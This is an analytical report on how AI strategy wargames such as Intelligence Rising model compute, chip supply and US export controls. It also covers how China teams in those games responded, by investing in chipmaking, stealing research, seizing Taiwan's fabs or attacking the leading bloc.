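# Chips, compute and export controls in AI strategy wargames, and what players on the side behind did

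## How a strategy game represents computing power and chip supply

AI strategy wargames are role-play exercises in which people act as governments and AI companies competing to build advanced AI. Think tanks, universities and research groups run them to teach and to learn how such a competition might go. China usually starts behind, in large part because it has less compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. The United States restricts China's supply of those chips through export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of chips or chipmaking equipment to another country or require a license for it. A game has to simplify compute and chip supply into resources that a team can spend, lose or fight over in an afternoon. The designers' simplifications affect what the laggard, the side that starts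 or falls behind in computing power or AI capability, can sensibly do.

### Teams, turns and adjudication

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or role-play in which participants respond to a scenario, usually within hours. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places it between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants mostly say what they would do, often without working out the consequences. A full-scale wargame runs for days and can take a year to plan.

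The players split into teams, which typically represent the US government, the Chinese government and one or more companies from each country. A facilitator runs the session. Some exercises add a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to judge what the teams' actions achieve.

At the start of a turn, the facilitator tells the teams the date, the state of the technology and the latest events. The teams then confer in private. In some games they choose actions from a list, and in others they write freeform actions in their own words, such as paying a foreign chipmaker to open a plant. The first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, gave each team two freeform actions a turn and a research budget to divide up, and a team could keep either secret. All teams committed to their choices before they knew what the others had chosen.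 The facilitator then resolved all the choices together, handling the secret ones privately. Under rules like these, one team can ban chip sales in the same turn that another offers a deal to avoid the ban.

Adjudication determines what an action achieves. The simplest method is to let the facilitator decide. Other games use dice, a computer model, an AI system, or a matrix that weighs the resources a team has put behind its action. Facilitators' judgments can differ, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their three facilitators' did over questions such as what happens when a government nationalizes a company. If a China team's chip project fails in a game that relies on the facilitator's judgment, the failure may reflect little more than the facilitator's opinion of Chinese industry.

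### Why chips matter in an AI race

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that compute is the part of AI that governments can most easily control, because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Algorithms and know-how, by contrast, leak across borders. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, largely in Taiwan. TSMC's machines come from the United States, Europe and Japan. The hardest to copy is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns and China cannot buy.

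A country's computing power depends on the quality of its chips multiplied by their quantity, as the former US official Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, lost access to TSMC and now depends on Chinese factories with older tools. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip had about four times the performance of Huawei's best and expected that ratio to grow six- or sevenfold in two years. If the United States started with ten times China's total output, he estimated, China would have to raise production 60 to 70 times to catch up. The exact multiple is uncertain because outsiders don't know Huawei's factory yields. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) also describes a large gap, citing reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would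 provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce. Both McGuire and Bresnick favor strict controls.

A shortage of chips does not lead directly to worse AI. Egan reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with roughly equal performance. She still expects frontier models to need more compute each year. A game designer has to decide how much losing chips sets a player back, and so takes a position on how chips affect AI progress, knowingly or not.

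### US controls as of December 2026

The United States restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019, extended the controls to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and tightened them a year later. One of the 2023 rules required foundries to get a license before supplying chips to two Chinese developers and their subsidiaries, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

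In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened US policy by moving Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that US customers have enough supply, and the rule in the Federal Register limits sales to China to half the volume shipped within the United States. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also restricting imports. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, it licensed the first limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's US-approved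 allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule that requires overseas data centers serving companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

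The most advanced chips remain off limits to China, and Congress is close to writing part of that ban into law. A measure headed for the annual defense bill would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Another bill would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). Neither was law in early December. A game written in 2023 around a flat ban therefore represents a stricter policy than the current one, at least for H200-class chips, and it probably has no rule for China refusing chips.

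### Design choices to look for

Anyone with a game's rules, or a decent account of a session, can check six things.

- Does compute have its own number? A game can instead fold it into a broader score for research strength, and then a chip ban and the departure of some star scientists can have exactly the same effect. The first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising tracked four resources for each team, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list as soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget. Compute was not among them.
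- Does the game track stock, flow or both? The compute stock is the computing power already installed, and the chip flow is what new chips add in a given period. An export ban cuts the flow and leaves the stock running. If a game has only a stock, the facilitator has to represent a ban by taking something away, which makes it closer to confiscation.
- Are export controls a premise or a move? Designers fix a premise before play, while a move is something a team can choose to do. When the controls are a premise, the US team cannot offer to lift them and the China team has nothing to bargain for.
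- How long does a new factory take to yield chips? A leading-edge plant takes years to build. In a game that covers eighteen months, realistic delays make domestic production useless as a reply, however much the China team spends on it.
- Which other routes to capability are open? The main ones are smuggling, renting data centers abroad, domestic production, seizing factories or shipments, and stealing model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them gets the model without paying for its training. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games. Where players write freeform actions, a route that the rules omit may still be open, and the facilitator decides.
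- Who plays China? Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games that the same facilitators reviewed, 28 took place in Britain or the United States, 8 were fully remote and none was in China. The facilitators also noticed that even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. A British graduate student speaking for Beijing has further to travel.

### The same ban in two games

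An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. The laggard starts with 40 units of compute and imports 10 more each turn. The leader bans chip exports in turn 1, but chips already on order keep arriving for two turns, so imports stop only in turn 3.

The laggard has one action to spend in reply. It can build a factory, which yields 6 units a turn from turn 3 onward. Or it can steal a shipment, which brings in 10 units immediately and works only once. To keep the sums simple, the theft always succeeds and the leader does not retaliate. The laggard's compute at the end of each turn is then:

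| Turn | No ban | Ban, no reply | Ban, factory | Ban, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 72 | 70 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 84 | 70 |

Theft recovers more compute through turn 3, and the factory recovers more from turn 4. By turn 6, the factory has recovered 24 of the 40 units that the laggard would otherwise have lost to the ban. A laggard should therefore build a factory if it expects the game to last at least four turns, and steal if it expects a shorter game. It also has two turns to negotiate before it loses anything. Even if it doesn't respond to the ban, its compute stops growing but doesn't fall.

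In a game with one research score, the same ban immediately takes 10 of the laggard's 40 points. This game has no per-turn supply for a factory to increase, but the facilitator can award the factory a lump sum, say the same 6 points. The theft is again worth 10. Building brings the laggard from 30 to 36, while stealing brings it back to 40 and cancels the ban completely, so stealing is the better reply however long the game lasts. A generous facilitator might restore the logic of the first game by awarding the factory 6 points every turn, so the better reply can depend on who runs the game.

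The same people could have played China in both games, but an observer who saw only the moves would describe China as patient in the first and thieving in the second. The leader's reasoning also changes, because a ban on a flow of chips has to come early to allow for the two turns it takes to have an effect, while a game with a single score lets the leader wait until the ban would hurt most.

### Teaching games and policy games

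How much a game can show also depends on its purpose. In a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize, Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of the Center for Gaming at the research organization RAND, described four types of game that can inform policy. A system exploration game shows how experts understand a problem, for example by having chip specialists play through a ban to see what they expect it to disrupt. An alternative conditions game compares decisions under different circumstances, so its designers might run the ban once with domestic production available and once without. An innovation game is meant to produce new options. An evaluation game measures the players' actions against a standard.

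Alternative conditions games would be the most useful for studying how the side behind behaves. They deliberately vary the circumstances, so with enough runs they could help distinguish a China team that escalated because of the ban from one that escalated because the rules left it no better option. A system exploration game can produce the same behavior, but it can't be used to distinguish between these causes.

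Many games fit none of these types because their main purpose is to teach. Intelligence Rising is one, although its designers think the freedom it gives players also makes it useful for exploring possible futures. A teaching game succeeds if players leave with an intuitive sense of the problem, and a vivid crisis may achieve that better than a likely one. Intelligence Rising's facilitators concede that they steer its stories in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally, because they helped design the game.

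Researchers at the Hoover Institution, who are building an open archive of wargames, hold that games can help explain how and why players arrived at an outcome, but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. Explaining an outcome requires some record of the players' reasons and a question narrow enough for those reasons to help answer. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a War on the Rocks article for people who commission games, Bartels writes that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. "How might an AI race unfold?" is a very broad question. If China teams keep making the same move in a game built around it, the sensible next step is a narrower game that changes only the chip rules.

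## Intelligence Rising: how its rules handle chips

In the version of Intelligence Rising that its published findings are based on, each team had one score for AI research capacity, which combined its researchers, data and compute. There was no separate score for compute. The designers first built the game around a shortage of researchers, and they seem to have added compute to the score later.

### From freeform role-play to a "policy tree"

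Intelligence Rising grew out of an exercise that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried in July 2017 with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher then developed it for two years as a freeform role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes using a random number generator.

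Players invested in AI hardware, negotiated over it and interfered with it, and the hardware supply chain came up in at least one scenario. But the game did not count chips, so the facilitator decided how bad a shortage was.

A five-day design sprint in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first structured version of the game. It had eight roles: the presidents and defense chiefs of China and the United States, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and Alphabet, Google's parent. The scarce input in this version was people. Each organization had a limited amount of AI "talent" to divide among its projects, and it rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Avin and colleagues added this limit to create scarcity and competition.

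That reflected what the designers saw in 2019, when good researchers were gathering at the AI company DeepMind and attracting others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that compute has since become a dominant reason a few companies hold so much power over AI.

A second sprint followed in February 2020. The designers then moved the game online because of the pandemic, and began testing a version on Google Slides and Discord that April. They simplified the research rules and gave the teams formal win conditions. They also added "concerns", harmful effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. The 43 games in the published analysis took place between September 2020 and July 2024, and the core rules of the online version did not change significantly in that time. Some groups played the online version in the same room, using laptops and phones.

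In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on newer research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. They left games that used it out of the analysis, so the findings describe an older version than some groups were already playing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game with cards and dice in which a team might play OpenAI or DeepSeek. The designers told Axios that they find the board game's results more instructive than those of the online version, whose players tend to lose interest or answer emails. The published findings come from the online rules, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not think that playing remotely directly changed the stories that emerged.

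The game is still in use. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, now oversees it and had an income of about £306,000 in the year to April 2025, according to OpenCharities.

### What happens in a turn

The game usually has four teams, representing a government and a technology company from each of the United States and China. Most teams have two or three people. Each turn represents two years, and games often cover ten to fourteen years, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* project page.

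*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated slide deck that introduces players to the rules, allots about half an hour to each turn. Teams negotiate and then choose two freeform policy actions, at least one of which must be public. Each team must also assign all its research capacity, which the slides still label "AI Talent (researchers)".

Policy actions draw on four resources. Hard power is military force. Soft power helps a team influence events, pass laws and attract talent. Cyber power lets it hack other teams or defend itself, and a budget pays for more power or more researchers. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to resolve an action, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. The facilitator also uses a good deal of judgment. If the US team tries to nationalize a company, for instance, the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

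Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each discovery lets teams develop products and capabilities that change their scores. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds a point of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Research can increase a team's capacity for further research, so a team that loses capacity early also loses some of what it would have gained later.

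The tree has four levels. The top level has two systems that count as radically transformative AI, the game's name for its most advanced technology. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a broad set of AI tools that together can do most tasks. A team that builds either one has to roll the dice to find out whether the system is safe.

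Global stability starts at 7 out of 10. It falls when teams don't address the harmful effects of AI or when the United States and China attack each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which it reaches 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Everyone loses if it reaches zero or if a team builds a transformative system without enough safety work. A team wins by building such a system safely, or by keeping one of its four resources three points above the next-highest team's for a full turn.

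Research capacity is not one of those four resources, so a team cannot win just by having the most compute. It has to turn its lead into discoveries or into products that raise its other scores. A team with weak research can still win on cyber power alone.

### Three actions and one score

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give several examples of how players build up research capacity. China invests in chip manufacturing, the US government gives more visas to AI researchers, and Tencent recruits through its popular video games. In another example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, which slows research at American companies. The rules treat all of these different actions as changes in research capacity.

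To start a chip factory program, for example, the China team writes that it will invest in domestic chipmaking, probably using its budget. The facilitator then rolls the dice. If the program succeeds, the facilitator raises the research capacity of either the Chinese government or Tencent.

A US visa scheme goes through the same steps. The US team proposes it, the facilitator rolls, and if the roll succeeds, the American side's capacity goes up. The new researchers might work for the government or a company, so the facilitator has to decide whose score to raise.

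The China team uses hard power to blockade Taiwan's exports. If this succeeds, the facilitator lowers the American teams' research capacity, which is the only way the rules represent the lost chips. Global stability may also fall if Washington responds with force or threats.

The published material does not give the size of these changes, so suppose that each successful action is worth one point. An American company starts at 6 and a Chinese company at 3. The visa scheme takes the American company to 7, the factory takes the Chinese company to 4, and the blockade returns the American company to 6, where it started. A real company in that position would have more researchers sharing fewer new chips, and they might have to drop planned experiments. More staff can make up for some lost compute by improving the algorithms, but they are unlikely to make up for all of it in every year of the race.

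The score also leaves out construction delays. With two-year turns, a factory that takes four years to build should start to help two turns later, and most games are long enough to make that a sensible investment. But the published rules contain no construction times, and the facilitator could add the point at once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did assume in their games that TSMC's planned production in Arizona would begin in 2026 or 2027, and they later noted that with a 2028 start, the loss of Taiwan's factories could be worse than they had modeled. So a facilitator could use knowledge of the industry to add delays to a game, but teams had no way to look them up and plan around them.

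The speed of the technology tree makes this more important. The designers made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts so that players would leave thinking progress might be quicker than they had expected. They now consider the pace surprisingly accurate. In a fast game, a factory with a realistic building time may not start producing chips until another team is about to finish, while a hired researcher can help immediately.

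The rules also leave out chip quality. A US team that wanted to copy current policy, which treats Nvidia's H200 more leniently than newer chips, could write that down as an action, but the facilitator would still have to turn it into a number of points. China might lose two points under a ban on all advanced chips and one under a ban on only the best, but that difference would depend entirely on the facilitator's choice.

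A loss of the same size also hurts a weak team more than a strong one. The public rules do not specify how many successes a research project needs. If one is enough, and if each unit of capacity gives one die that succeeds on a 5 or a 6, a team with *n* dice on a project succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. That is 33 percent with one die, 56 percent with two, 87 percent with five and 91 percent with six. Losing one die therefore lowers the chance of success by about 4 percentage points for a team with six dice and about 22 for a team with two. Under these odds, a leader would have good reason to attack a rival's capacity even if it could lose the same amount in return. These figures would change if projects needed several successes.

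Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that disruptions to the chip supply tend to slow AI progress without stopping it. This is plausible, but combining everything into a single score would produce much the same result even if it weren't true. A team that loses its chip supply still gets credit for its researchers and data, so it keeps some dice and continues to make discoveries. Its progress would stop only if the facilitator took away nearly all its capacity. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how long an actual AI company could keep up without new chips.

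The score also doesn't determine who a blockade hurts. TSMC has made chips for both Chinese and American companies, so closing its export routes could hurt both, depending on the year and the export rules in force. The published example mentions only the slowdown at US-based companies. A facilitator could lower China's score too, but might well forget to during a busy turn.

### No rule for export controls

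The slides don't mention export controls. Avin and colleagues list tariffs, espionage, sabotage and the poaching of staff among the hostile actions in their early games, but not controls on chip sales. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't include such controls in their table of recurring play either. The table does describe a disruption to the chip trade, but it runs in the opposite direction from US policy, with China cutting off Taiwan's exports and American companies slowing down.

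Some US teams may still have tried a ban. Four teams taking two actions per turn over five turns make 40 policy actions in a game, or roughly 1,700 in 43 games, and the table covers only patterns the facilitators remembered and grouped together. It would be a little surprising if nobody had restricted chip sales to China, especially after Washington did so in October 2022. The missing entry suggests that the facilitators did not notice such bans as a recurring strategy.

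A team that wanted a ban would have had to write it as a freeform action, most naturally using soft power, which covers legislation. If the dice roll succeeded, the facilitator would lower the Chinese side's research capacity. The ban would then take away capacity China already had, unless the facilitator chose to reduce its future gains instead. China could first formally respond in the next turn, two years later in game time. By then, a real chip company would have redesigned its products and smugglers would have found new routes. The facilitator could account for these responses in the ban's result or ignore them.

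The companies that sell chips have no team in the usual setup. The designers tried a wider range of players in the early freeform games, but found that those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to keep a four-hour game manageable, but then nobody represents Nvidia's interest in selling to China, or the interest of Taiwan or the Netherlands in keeping a customer. A US team can impose a ban without persuading any of them, unless the facilitator speaks for them.

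The published accounts also leave unclear whether US controls were ever part of the starting situation. The 43 games ran from two years before the October 2022 controls to almost two years after them, under the same core rules. In a 2023 game, the facilitator could have told players that the controls already existed. China's lower score would then have reflected a policy that its team had no part in. Or the facilitator could have left the subject for players to raise.

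The policy tree might have changed how the game treats export controls. A menu of ready-made AI policies would be a natural place for them, and players who saw a chip ban on a card would be more likely to try it. This is only a guess, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not list the policies on the tree.

### The later compute mechanic

The designers eventually created a separate compute mechanic at a participant's request. They mention it in one sentence, in a passage about how contentious compute had become in most games. They don't explain whether it tracks installed chips, new supply or both, or whether teams can trade chips or lose them to a ban. They report no results from it. The introductory slides, CSER's page and Axios' account of the board game don't describe it either.

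Some of the 43 games may have used it, since the table of recurring play lists "Compute (game mechanic)" among the rules relevant to Taiwan. The simplest reading, though, is that "compute" there is loose shorthand for part of the combined score. The same table places compute inside research capacity, and its entry on supply disruptions describes a blockade of Taiwan as lowering other teams' research capacity. The designers' statement that the core rules did not change significantly during the period supports this reading, although a facilitator could have tested an extra mechanic in a game or two without mentioning it.

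Any records of games with the new mechanic would be well worth publishing. The same facilitators have used both sets of chip rules, so a comparison could hold their habits and opinions roughly constant. Even a few games might show whether teams still go after Taiwan when they can build up a separate supply of chips.

### Who starts behind

The published rules and findings do not include the teams' starting scores, which would help show how far behind China was and in which areas. The only starting value they give is 7 out of 10 for global stability, which all teams share.

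Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that American companies have advantages in talent, which the Chinese state and its company must overcome to succeed. They also find that American companies tend to reach radically transformative AI first when neither government gets very involved. This could be either because the American company starts with more research capacity, or because the scores start out equal but facilitators treat American companies' actions more generously, expecting those companies to do better.

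Even a full list of starting scores would not fully show whether a team was short of chips, because a low score for research capacity could mean too few researchers, too little data or too few chips. A China team in these games may have been behind without being short of compute.

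## Intelligence Rising: what the China teams did

In about a third of the most recent games of Intelligence Rising, the China team invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC's chip factories, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. China teams also invested in chipmaking, recruited researchers, stole American research and, late in some games, attacked an American company that was about to win. This account comes from three facilitators' memories of the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They had filled in a written record for 17 of those games.

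### How the facilitators collected their findings

Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. After each game, the facilitator filled in a form recording who had played, any changes to the format, and what happened in the early, middle, late and final stages. The facilitator also ranked eleven themes by how prominent they had been, including military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

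For the study, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who was not a facilitator, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. Each facilitator separately listed the storylines, strategies and behavior that had recurred, and together they sorted the lists into twelve clusters. They did not count how many games each event occurred in. The facilitators acknowledge that they had compared notes throughout those years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be.

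Of the 43 games, 28 took place in Britain and the United States, eight were remote, three were in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. Players came from university courses, student groups, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among others. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the risks of AI. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

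Because nobody counted, the study is vague about how often things happened:

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| China invaded Taiwan and took TSMC's factories, mainly for compute | About a third of "the most recent games" |
| A team stole model weights or algorithmic secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| The side behind in technology attacked the leader | "Quite a few" games |
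| Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly | A "few" games |
| A team that could deploy radically transformative AI delayed because of safety concerns | No games |

### Taking Taiwan's chip factories

Teams fought over compute in most games. A third of recent games ended in an invasion of Taiwan, and in those games compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward the island. Losing TSMC set American and other Western companies back significantly, because they could then get new chips only from factories elsewhere. China could increase its own compute if it managed to restart TSMC's production.

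Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't define "most recent", but their preprint lists 15 games in 2023 and 2024, and a third of those is five. Counting from the first US controls on AI chips in October 2022 gives 17 games, and a third of those is about six. So the figure probably rests on half a dozen invasions at most.

The study doesn't report whether the US team had cut off China's chips in these games, or whether China was behind when it invaded, so it is unclear whether the invasions were a response to export controls. A China team that was ahead might also have taken the factories to keep its lead.

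The invasions may have become more common over time. The facilitators single out recent games, and 26 of the 43 games took place before the October 2022 controls. They also noticed that players knew more about AI risk in later years. Players who had read about chip bans in the news would be more likely to think of TSMC. But the study gives no rate for the earlier games to compare with the one-third rate in recent games.

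The rules gave a China team a good reason to prefer seizing Taiwan's chip factories to blockading Taiwan's exports or building factories of its own. Suppose again that an American company has 6 points of research capacity, a Chinese company has 3, and each successful action moves a score by one. A Chinese chip factory program narrows the gap from three points to two. A blockade does the same by taking a point from the American company. If China captures the factories and restarts them, the American company loses a point, the Chinese company gains one, and the gap falls to one. If the factories never run again, the gap still falls to two, as it would with a blockade.

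Restarting TSMC's fabs would be harder in reality, because the company's foreign suppliers would presumably stop sending parts and engineers. In the game, the facilitator decided whether production resumed.

Even in the best case in this example, the American company is still ahead. That may help explain why the facilitators put Taiwan in a cluster they describe as common but not "determinative". They report that military force often played no major role before the end of a game. When it did, the cause was usually Taiwan, and the fighting was important but generally didn't change who won. Disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and they also caused instability and mistrust.

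The Taiwan finding leaves unclear who blockaded whom. The facilitators refer to "a naval blockade of China", but their example has China blocking Taiwan's chip exports. The wording may be a slip. If it is accurate, another country cut off China in some of these confrontations, which would make China's use of force look more like a response.

According to the facilitators, military conflict reduced data center capacity on both sides, lowered the number of researchers, destroyed safety research, and gave teams a reason to rush to deploy their systems. They write that conflict never improved a game's outcome.

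### Building, stealing and pooling

All teams, not just those behind, tried to increase their research capacity. The facilitators' examples include China investing in chipmaking, Alphabet opening research centers in Europe and Africa, and Tencent paying for university scholarships. They don't report how the Chinese chip programs turned out or whether any China team had enough time to benefit from them. This gap matters because domestic production is the most obvious peaceful response to a chip shortage.

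Theft could help the China teams much faster. In one of the study's examples, the Chinese government secretly hacks Alphabet, monitors its research and copies the results. In another, it bribes Chinese citizens who work at Western AI companies. American teams used such methods too, including a joint operation by the US government and Microsoft against a secret Tencent project.

By the late game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with weaker research could then steal the other's advances. Companies and governments sometimes combined their cyber power to protect a laboratory, but an attack could still succeed on a lucky roll.

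A theft in the last turn could erase a lead built over the whole game. If nobody stopped the thief, both blocs could deploy radically transformative AI, and each had to make its own safety roll. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, for instance, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. Theft, the trailing side's best way to catch up, could therefore make a disaster much more likely.

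A real country with few chips could run a stolen model only on the computers it had, so a rival with ten times the compute could run far more copies. The published rules include no compute requirement for running a model, so stealing one may have been more useful in the game than in practice.

China teams also gained from working closely with their technology company, usually Tencent or the search company Baidu. The facilitators introduced the government and the company as separate teams, but the players typically sat together unprompted for most of the game and planned jointly. Together they could put four policy actions a turn toward one plan. US government players had to spend their early turns persuading American companies to cooperate, often by offering something in return. Those companies also went behind the government's back much more often than Chinese companies did.

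Governments on both sides often tried to take over their companies toward the end of the game. This was easier for China. An American government usually faced extra dice rolls and tended to settle for a partnership that left the company in charge of deployment. In one example, nationalizing Baidu raises China's cyber power enough to give it a decisive advantage. A China team could win this way even if it was well behind in AI research.

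The race was also closer when the Chinese state got heavily involved and the American state did not. The China teams made up for weaker research with better coordination, which did not require more chips. Much of that coordination came from the players' assumptions about how Beijing deals with its companies.

### Attacks on the front-runner

In quite a few games, the facilitators saw a pattern they call "bad losers", in which one bloc is about to build radically transformative AI and the other attacks to prevent it. In their example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close and launch a cyber operation to halt its research, or to steal the technology if they get in. In other games the attack was military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

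The runner-up was sometimes the American bloc, meaning the US government with Alphabet or Microsoft, so players representing the American side attacked too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many attacks came from each side, and a simple count would be misleading anyway. American companies led in games with little government involvement, which would put China in second place more often. China teams could then have launched most of the attacks even if American teams were just as willing to attack when behind.

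States sometimes used force because companies in the other country were neglecting safety. The facilitators saw this more often from China, when two American companies were racing each other, so the two sides may have differed here. A China team in that position could say, with some justification, that it was protecting everyone, but it would also be stopping its rivals from winning.

The facilitators think the state that is behind attacks because it sees the other side's success as a threat to its existence, since whoever deploys the technology first might permanently impose its values on everyone else. They frequently saw strong safety work wasted because the state that was behind started a war to prevent that outcome. Over the years they became more worried about such wars and more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western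 states. They want any agreement to protect both democratic and non-democratic governments.

The scoring also encouraged attacks. A team lost if its rival safely built the technology or if global stability collapsed, so a desperate attack at the end had no downside for players who cared only about winning. Most players probably cared about more than winning, since they were supposed to act as a government would, and a government would much rather come second than be destroyed.

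Agreements didn't reliably prevent these endings. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team didn't comply, and the defector had significant research resources. A team that was behind and had little research had less to gain from secretly breaking the agreement, and more reason to worry that the leader would break it.

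### Were the China teams more careful?

Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. China teams put research capacity into safety, or had Tencent do it, and raised the subject with American companies. The facilitators describe the China teams as relatively consistent and typically more predictable than the US teams. The companies seemed less responsible than either government, especially near the end.

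Some of this consistency came from the rules. The US team faced an election every two turns, which the facilitator settled with a dice roll, and a new president often abandoned the previous one's agreements. There is no sign that China faced an equivalent, such as a succession crisis. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game.

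The facilitators also observe that when China won the race, the risks had often been reduced as much as possible. This is weak evidence that China was unusually careful, because a team that deployed an unsafe system did not win. Any team that won by building the technology had either made it safe enough or been lucky with the dice. Showing that China was more careful would require comparing the safety work behind Chinese and American attempts, including the failed ones.

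The players' own views are another possible explanation. Many of them worked on AI risk or were training to, and in almost every game at least one team championed safety. The facilitators suspect this could reflect the players' personal biases, or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. A China team of such players might well fund safety research regardless of what Beijing would do.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting. No team, Chinese or American, delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Some groups did pause earlier, before any team was about to deploy it, and the facilitators report that this frequently led to better outcomes.

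### The "Singapore Agreement" game

The facilitator and players of one early game published their recollections of it. LessWrong's index of gaming posts dates their write-up to March 5, 2021, and they had played the previous Saturday, February 27. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a remote game on that date for a non-academic training group, with Gruetzemacher as facilitator, so this was almost certainly one of the 43.

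One person played China, one played Tencent, two played the US government and one played Alphabet. The China player had played the game before, and later admitted that this was a little unfair to the others.

From the first turn, the China player spent heavily on secret actions to build up cyber power. The dice rolls went badly in the first two rounds, but the investment kept producing gains and eventually gave China a large lead. Publicly, China used 4 points of soft power to declare that rapid AI progress threatened the world, that China was behind, and that it wanted the United States and Alphabet to share their intellectual property and methods. It promised to act responsibly if they did, and said it would otherwise have to concentrate on catching up.

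This is a clear case of the side behind using its weakness to bargain. China had little advanced research to trade, so it offered restraint, with some success. Alphabet spent a round rebuilding its budget, then moved toward safety research under pressure from both governments. The China player also pressed for some of Alphabet's researchers to move to China and Tencent, and persuaded the US team that this would make the competition more even.

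Meanwhile the US team was working on a treaty. It began as a pledge to publish safety research and grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. Under the agreement, the United States would stop Alphabet from doing research that made AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would share safety results. The talks took three turns, or about six years of game time. The players remember the timing of the signatures differently.

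The agreement had no arbiter, and it did not bind the companies that the facilitator controlled, which continued to make progress. An earlier draft had China join a ban on hacking and give up a point of cyber power, but the China player left that clause out of the final version. The US player had to sign in a hurry and did not notice. China kept building its cyber forces, and the China player later described the diplomacy as a useful distraction from them.

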